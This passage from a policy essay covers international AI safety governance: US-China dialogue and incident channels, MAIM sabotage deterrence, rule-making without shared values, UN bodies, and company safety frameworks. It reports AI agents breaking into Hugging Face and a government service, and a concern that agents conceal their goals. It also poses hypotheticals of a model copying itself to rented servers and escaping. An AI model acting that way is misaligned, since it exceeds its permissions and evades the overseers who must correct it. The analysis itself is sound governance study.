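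Meanwhile, the alliance that Amodei wanted is taking shape. In mid-November 2026, days before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, the United States and eight partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, lists the partners as Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign the following week. Some outlets, including Deccan Chronicle in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), counted nine founding partners.

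The declaration is part of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the design of a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may be in different countries, and that the partners now treat their security as a shared responsibility. The partners also promised better protection for AI technology that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It is a pact about supply chains and contains no reported offer to China, so it leaves out the half of Amodei's strategy in which the coalition uses its lead to reach an agreement.

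### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a strategy that doesn't need a signed agreement. They argue that a government watching a rival race towards superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may die if it loses control of the system.

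A state that feared a rival's AI project could start with espionage and then covertly sabotage the project, for instance by having insiders tamper with a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in this position, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. Governments could make the standoff safer by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. Over time, inspections could replace some of the threats.

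A state cannot escape this approach by refusing to sign an agreement, which is its great advantage, but someone has to decide when to attack. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Ordinary AI research and a bid for superintelligence may look alike from outside, especially if the decisive advance is a better algorithm.

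Whether it makes sense for a government to sabotage a rival's AI project depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose it believes that the project has probability r of causing a disaster, and that sabotage would prevent the disaster with probability s but start a war with probability w. If the disaster and the war would be equally bad, sabotage makes sense only when s × r is greater than w. If r is 30% and s is 50%, the risk of war must be below 15%. If r is only 5%, with the same s, the risk must be below 2.5%. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible therefore can't credibly threaten sabotage, while one that thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might accept a high risk of nuclear war.

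Sabotage also only delays the target. It can repair its computers, spread them over more sites or move them underground, which is likely to make the next attack more violent. Once states have threatened to sabotage each other's data centres, an accidental fire at one could look like an act of war. A government that relied on MAIM would still need a way to talk to its rival in a crisis.

### The talks of 2026

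The United States and China have begun to set up such a line of communication. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks, where the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks included the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

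Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The White House said the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It said they had also agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents".

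"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's announcement doesn't use it. The disagreement may be harmless for now, but it would matter in a binding text, because a rule about "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or, as researchers use the term, nothing that exists yet.

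Recent accidents show why a channel is useful. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation.

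A warning system works only if officials know when to use it and someone answers. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The precedent is discouraging, because US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the system requires only that the two countries recognise shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust.

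It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but says it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

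After Shenzhen, Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither version. Either version would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons if China confirmed it and both sides defined it.

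So far the talks have produced no slowdown. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dialogue also depends heavily on the wider relationship between the two countries, which is too weak a foundation for a safety measure that has to last for decades. It began within trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

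### Those without a seat

Governments outside the two-power talks would have to live with the results without having shaped them. They can speak in other forums, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first opened to all 193 members in July 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes. But Washington and Beijing may already have decided which chips a country can buy before it speaks in Geneva. The two could also agree on terms that protect their own lead, such as a ban on new frontier developers that exempts their existing companies.

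Supporters of a bilateral start can reply that smaller countries would benefit from fewer dangerous systems whether or not they took part in the talks. A catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese model would harm them too, and waiting for everyone's approval would leave them exposed for longer. This argument is convincing for an incident channel, which requires nothing of outsiders, but less so for a limit on chips or training, which they would have to help enforce despite having no say in writing it.

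Some of those countries also have more power than a focus on the United States and China suggests. TSMC, which makes advanced chips, is in Taiwan, and ASML, which makes the machines used to produce them, is in the Netherlands. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 24 November, the United States added several South-East Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba, according to a Caixin headline. A two-country agreement on computing would therefore need help from several other governments almost from the start.

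An agreement between the two governments would bind companies without making them parties to it, and some companies have asked to be bound. But a dangerous incident is likely to begin on a company's computers, and a government can pass on only what the company tells it. Lim and Kok point out that the proposed alert system has no role for private firms. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage. Companies would have reason to delay reporting an incident if a prompt report could halt their work, so the alert system would need to be backed by a legal duty to report.

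Companies that support the bilateral approach may also have mixed motives. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say the United States must protect its lead. Export controls hold back their Chinese competitors, so Chinese officials are unlikely to accept either company as a neutral judge of what safety requires.

Independent hackers would have no part in talks between the United States and China. Proponents reply that most individuals can't train a frontier model, and that what they can do depends on what large developers publish. A limit on the most capable American and Chinese models would also limit what anyone could later download, steal or copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that the two rivals have a reason to cooperate, because neither wants terrorists to have AI that could help them make a biological weapon. It proposes tracking advanced chips and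 protecting model weights from theft.

That reply works for future models as long as both governments also control what their companies publish, but at present they are competing to publish more. China is promoting its cheap open-source models around the world, and in September 2026 Bessent said that the United States needed more of its own to counter them. Once either side releases a capable model, no later agreement between the two governments can take back the abilities it gives individuals.

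## The case for agreeing on rules without agreeing on values

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a new incident channel even though they used different names for its subject. Parties that share little beyond a practical aim have made larger agreements. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in 1947, recalled that someone was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why". In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

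A Chinese official, a Californian executive and a volunteer programmer are unlikely ever to agree on what AI is for, or on how much power a state should have over its citizens. If they had to agree on these questions before adopting safety rules, all three would remain exposed to accidents that none of them wants. But people can follow the same rule for different reasons. If the rule omits those reasons, each government can defend it at home in its own terms, and nobody has to concede that a rival's political system is right.

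### Overlapping consensus and incompletely theorised agreements

The philosopher John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus in a 1987 article and in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens whose religious and moral doctrines will never converge can still maintain a stable democracy if they support the same principles of justice, each for reasons within their own doctrine. A religious believer may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because people need to choose their own way of life.

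Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it is too weak to win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so toleration was likely to end once either side could impose its faith. In an overlapping consensus, each side believes the agreed principle is right and keeps following it after the balance of power changes.

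In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people often agree on an outcome without agreeing on a theory that would justify it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems depend on these species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without agreeing on why.

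When people disagree, Rawls looks for a more abstract principle they can all accept, while Sunstein looks for agreement on a particular case or a narrow rule. Rawls's overlapping consensus takes longer to form, but the shared principle can guide decisions in new cases. Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement can form quickly, but it may settle only the case in front of the parties. In practice it can also include parties who accept the rule purely out of self-interest and who may leave when their interests change.

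Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that when people disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles for AI systems to follow rather than to discover the true ones. He suggested human rights as one candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus, because people can defend them from within several cultural traditions. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the rift between researchers who worry about the present harms of AI and those who worry about more powerful systems in the future. They proposed that the two camps work together on selected policies that both want, while keeping their own outlooks.

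Neither paper describes a bargain between rival states, which, unlike two camps of researchers, have armies and spy on each other. For governments, Sunstein's approach is the more realistic place to start because it doesn't require Beijing to endorse individual rights as Americans understand them, or Washington to endorse the Chinese state's authority over speech.

### A rule that passes and a rule that fails

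Suppose that anyone operating an AI system must tell a national office within 72 hours if the system breaks into someone else's computers, injures or kills people, or disrupts an essential service. The office must then warn its counterparts in any other country that may be affected.

A Chinese ministry could accept this rule because it values public order and state supervision of companies. It would promptly learn what had gone wrong at Chinese developers and receive warnings about American systems it cannot inspect.

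A US company could accept a common duty to report accidents for commercial reasons. It would learn from its competitors' accidents before repeating them. A company that admits to an accident may also look worse than a rival that hides one, and a common duty to report would reduce that disadvantage.

Open-source developers might support the rule even if they care about neither public order nor revenue. Many believe users should be able to find out how software fails, and the reports would show developers what to repair. They might also prefer a duty to report over limits on what they can publish. But they could not accept a duty to report everything strangers do with copies of their models, because they have no way of knowing. The rule therefore applies to whoever operates a system, not to whoever wrote it. Criminals would ignore the rule, but their victims could still report an attack.

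A rule is easier to adopt when the parties can support it for different reasons, but how long it lasts depends partly on how many reasons each party has for keeping it. Suppose any single reason has a 30% chance of lapsing within ten years, independently of the others. If three parties have one reason each, the chance that all three still support the rule after ten years is 0.7³, or 34%. If each has two reasons and either would be enough, the chance is 0.91³, or 75%.

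Governments with opposed ideologies have accepted a similar duty before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. That September, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

Now suppose the rule instead says that AI systems must not produce political material that endangers public order. The ministry could accept it, since Chinese law already restricts what chatbots may say. A US company might accept it too, if it took the words to mean incitement to riot. But if someone asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the ministry wants the chatbot to refuse, the company wants it to answer, and the open-source developer wants to leave the choice to the user. Keeping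 quiet about their reasons doesn't help the parties agree, because those reasons lead them to demand conflicting actions in the same case. All three would accept a narrower rule against sexual images of children, since they want the same images blocked.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Several bodies are already trying to find rules, or at least facts, that rivals can agree on. The United Nations handles the science and the politics of AI in separate bodies. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it informs policy without prescribing it, does not cover military AI, and does not need UN approval for its findings. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian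 computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). On 21 September the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

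The panel's independence probably helped it publish within about two months of the break-in. On the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI panel's findings don't bind any government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority unless they balance credibility among scientists with legitimacy among governments.

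The political discussion takes place at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that governments, companies and academics all spoke at the Dialogue's first session, a two-day meeting in Geneva that ended on 7 July. Participants called for a shift from abstract ethics to practical steps, but the meeting produced appeals rather than rules. Xinhua reports that the next session will take place in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate covers "stakeholders" as well as governments, which could include open-source groups, but nothing that companies or individuals say there binds them.

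### The network of national institutes

Government bodies that test AI models have cooperated more practically. Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in November 2023, and a network now links such bodies in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents, looking especially at cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

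The network's members no longer describe their purpose in the same way, if they ever did. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the American institute's name that June, with a new emphasis on innovation, and in October 2026 renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It has survived these changes partly because governments that fear AI and governments that mainly want to sell it both find it useful to measure what a model can do.

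This is an incompletely theorised agreement, but it was easy to reach because most of the members are American allies and China does not belong. Neither companies nor individuals are members, but companies take part by letting the institutes test their models, and anyone can use Inspect, a free testing tool that the British institute published in 2024.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has brought American and Chinese developers into the same exercise. In May 2026 it hosted a scientific meeting that led to the second edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Academics, nonprofit researchers and staff from the British, Japanese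 and South Korean institutes also contributed, as did staff from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. The process has no separate role for independent hackers.

The contributors looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share with minimal risk to themselves. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison works because an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer.

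The Consensus draws on work by Bucknall and colleagues, who asked in a 2025 paper which areas of AI safety research geopolitical rivals could cooperate on. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They thought the most suitable areas were shared protocols and research on verifying agreements.

Risk thresholds also do well on these questions. A company can tell its rivals which score on a hacking test would make it delay a model's release, and it need not reveal how it built the model. A training method that makes every model more capable does badly, even if its inventors developed it for safety work. Tests for skill in making biological weapons fall in between. Two governments could compare their procedures and results, but someone might learn from the test questions how to do harm.

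Open-weight models give rival countries another reason to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a careless release in either country could expose the other to nearly state-of-the-art capabilities. Both benefit from better ways to test whether someone could retrain a model to cause harm.

Safety is harder to separate from competition in research on AI agents. Bengio and colleagues say doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of agents, so progress on these problems would help sales as well as safety. A company that solved them first would have a better product than its rivals and a good reason to keep the method secret.

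The 2026 edition also lists ten principles for managing agents. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it. The research priorities that apply to every area include shared incident reporting. But the Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement rather than a policy document, and no company has to follow it.

### China's proposals

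China supports a framework centred on the United Nations and has also founded an organisation of its own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a UN-centred framework. The report came from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba Cloud and academics from Europe, Russia and Brazil. The report includes a complaint that some countries seek strategic advantage through "export controls and technological blockades". Many readers in Beijing would agree with this. An American official could hardly sign a text containing it, even if the safety recommendations were acceptable, so Sunstein's advice would be to take it out.

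The committee's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), was more practical. It assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report recommends joint work on safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, incident reporting, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. Contributors included Huawei, Baidu and Nokia's Shanghai company. The recommendation on incidents closely resembles the one from Singapore. This similarity suggests that experts in rival countries can agree on such a rule, but it doesn't show that their governments will adopt it.

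The Chinese government's own organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders, and describes WAICO as part of a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. The break with the UN isn't complete, since Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) notes that the founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

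Five more countries (Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Brunei and Sudan) signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had decided to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*. These countries need not share China's politics to see some benefit in joining. WAICO will focus on practical help for developing countries, and President Xi has separately promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

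WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI products work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Independent developers might therefore benefit from WAICO, but they and companies have no seat because its members are states. In November China was still working to get the organisation running, and WAICO had produced no safety rules. The United States has not joined, so the leading American developers are beyond WAICO's reach.

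### Can such thin agreements restrain anyone?

Critics can fairly say that neither these bodies nor the declarations governments have signed at AI summits have yet made a developer give up anything valuable. Some of the best evidence for this complaint comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A shared research agenda does little to change those incentives.

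Supporters can reply that thin agreements sometimes grow into strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked countries to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not require them to cut any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, followed two years later. The 1992 climate convention began similarly, but global emissions kept rising for decades. One important difference is that industry could replace ozone-depleting chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas almost every economy ran on fossil fuels. If the same is true of AI, a thin agreement will grow into a strong one only if safe systems cost little more than unsafe ones, the condition Christiano emphasised.

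A duty to report could also help before then. A company that has to tell its government about a break-in has more reason to prevent one, and a record of past incidents would help negotiators decide which limits are worth having. But the duty is unlikely to deter a developer that expects an enormous reward for taking a risk.

### Does vague wording store up disputes?

Negotiators can also hide a disagreement behind a phrase that each side reads differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Iran says the right includes enrichment, and the United States disputes this. The phrase made it easier for countries to sign in 1968, but later governments have argued over its meaning for more than twenty years.

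An incompletely theorised agreement can still define the parties' duties exactly while leaving their reasons unstated, as the 72-hour reporting rule is meant to do.

Exact wording helps less in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented server without permission, then shuts down before doing any damage. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident by consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property, so this event might not count, even though they also want countries to share near misses. A researcher who fears losing control of AI would consider it extremely important, while a ministry concerned with public order might see nothing to report. An arbitrator would normally settle this by asking what the rule was for, but these parties never agreed on its purpose.

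Governments could agree in advance on who decides later changes to the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, members try to reach consensus on tighter limits for chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can bind everyone. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical committee add new kinds of incident to a list each year, perhaps with advice from the UN panel. Governments would have to give up some control, and those that had signed because they had to do so little would have the most reason to refuse.

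## The case for letting companies set and spread safety practice

Governments can take years to agree on a rule, while a company can change how its AI model behaves for every customer in a day. National laws are slow too. Committees of the US House of Representatives approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). People who want companies to lead on safety would have them use today's safety methods now and have legislators pass laws later.

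Only a few companies would have to act. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted "at least five frontier AI labs". Their engineers know how they trained each model, see how people try to misuse it, and can test a fix before outsiders learn of the problem. Their products are also used in many countries. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, has more than 30 million paid seats, so a safeguard that Microsoft adds to it can protect people whose governments have signed no AI safety agreement.

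Web encryption spread in a similar way. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted website "Not secure", which gave site owners around the world a reason to encrypt without a treaty requiring it. But the label cost Google almost nothing. AI companies are likely to spread safeguards that are cheap or that customers want much more readily than a pause that costs them revenue.

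### How practice spreads

A company usually starts by writing a rule for itself. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. These frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the tests and safeguards the company will apply as a model gets close to having them. Competitors can copy a published framework for free, and customers can ask why a company doesn't have one.

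Technical standards let buyers check such practices. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an auditor can certify how a company manages its AI. A hospital without its own AI experts can then ask for the certificate. The certificate covers the company's procedures, though, so it doesn't prove that a particular model is safe.

Buyers can also make safety a condition of doing business. Since 2004 the major payment card companies have required shops that accept their cards to follow a common security standard, and shops that refuse can lose the ability to take cards. Banks and governments could set similar conditions for AI suppliers. Insurers can also push for safety because they pay for accidents. In the 1890s American fire insurers supported the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Insurers have a weaker incentive to limit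 catastrophes, because an insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion pays the same whether the damage reaches $2 billion or $200 billion.

A large market's rules can spread abroad because it is often cheaper for developers to build one version of a product for everyone. Turchin and colleagues suggest that if the most developed countries banned dangerous self-improving systems, their laws might act as a proxy for a global ban. But a company can also withhold a product from a market with strict rules, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its AI models in the European Union.

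### Safety as a product

Turchin and colleagues also propose selling safety methods. If someone invented a reliable way to make any AI pursue the goals its builder chose, every sensible builder would want it, even those who don't care about the public, because nobody wants to lose control of their own system. Buying the method would also be cheaper than inventing one. The seller could offer it as a toolkit, or as a service that includes training and adaptation to each customer's system. Turchin and colleagues expect selling the method to reach more builders than publishing a paper would.

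This is the most attractive version of the company-led approach because it gives companies a reason to take part without negotiation. A Chinese company and an American one could each buy the same method out of self-interest.

The safety method has the same flaw as Christiano's safe systems, which would also obey a harmful owner. Suppose the method cuts an honest builder's chance of causing a catastrophe by accident from 10% to 1%, but raises a malicious builder's chance of causing one on purpose from 30% to 90%. Selling to everyone then reduces the total danger only if fewer than about 13% of buyers are malicious. A seller can reduce the danger by offering the method as a service and refusing suspicious customers. If the method is sold as a toolkit, the seller loses control after the first sale because buyers can copy the toolkit.

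### The commitments from Seoul to Brussels

Companies made their first broad set of safety promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep their models below them, and publish all this before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

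No treaty at the time covered developers in so many countries. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no one could penalise a company that missed the deadline for publishing its framework. By the end of 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, none of them Chinese.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drawn up by the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to create safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their systems. These promises overlap with those from Seoul but include no comparable pledge to stop development at a threshold. Testing also shows signs of converging. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark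 described the results as similar to his company's.

American companies cooperate more closely through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that four of them founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They pay for independent safety research and have had an agreement to share information since March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any start-ups, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out.

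The European Union has gone furthest in turning company practice into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, in many cases let outside evaluators test their models, and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

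Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Musk's company, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

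The code is good evidence that governments can follow companies' lead, because much of its safety chapter resembles frameworks companies had already written. It also shows why Felstead calls his proposals "lab-first" without wanting to minimise the role of government. Regulators had workable voluntary frameworks to copy, and the Act then raised the minimum for developers that had done less.

### Testing a rival's models

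A company may overlook a weakness in its own model because the same people designed the training and the tests. A rival has different methods and a good reason to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for invented facts and behaviour the developers had not intended. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed.

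OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made the arrangement formal in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, summarized the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have tested the other's released models through the ordinary programming interface, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

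Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning also creates legal danger, because a company that releases a model after a rival has objected can no longer say it didn't know about the risk. Musk, who has suggested a similar idea, said the liability would be "enormous".

The first two worries seem weaker under the reported terms. A paying customer can already question a released model, and training on the answers would have breached the contractual promise to keep no data. The fear of liability is harder to dismiss, since it grows as the test becomes more useful. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing probably has to be compulsory, so that a careful company isn't the only one with a record of warnings. Even a compulsory version of this deal would have left a large gap, though.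 It excluded unreleased models, so a rival would have found a dangerous ability only after the public could use it.

### When prevention fails

Company frameworks are mostly plans for preventing harm. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they leave companies unprepared to act together once prevention has failed. Even a safeguard that works in 99% of dangerous situations has a 63% chance of failing at least once across 100 independent ones.

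Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, a named group must require stronger safeguards or withhold the model. But each trigger applies to one category of danger and one company's decisions. The triggers don't cover a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that escapes but fails to improve itself.

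Suppose such a model copies itself onto rented servers. Its developer wants the cloud provider to preserve the copy as evidence, but the provider wants to erase it. A second developer has a model with the same weakness and must decide whether to take it offline, which could cost millions of dollars if the fault proves harmless. A government agency learns about the incident from the news. Each organisation may have followed its own plan perfectly, but they would be discussing a joint response for the first time during the emergency.

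Companies have little reason to plan for emergencies on their own because, like other safety work, such planning mostly benefits people who don't pay for it. A precise public plan also limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers disagree about where the danger begins and can't tell how others would respond, so they may also fail to cooperate.

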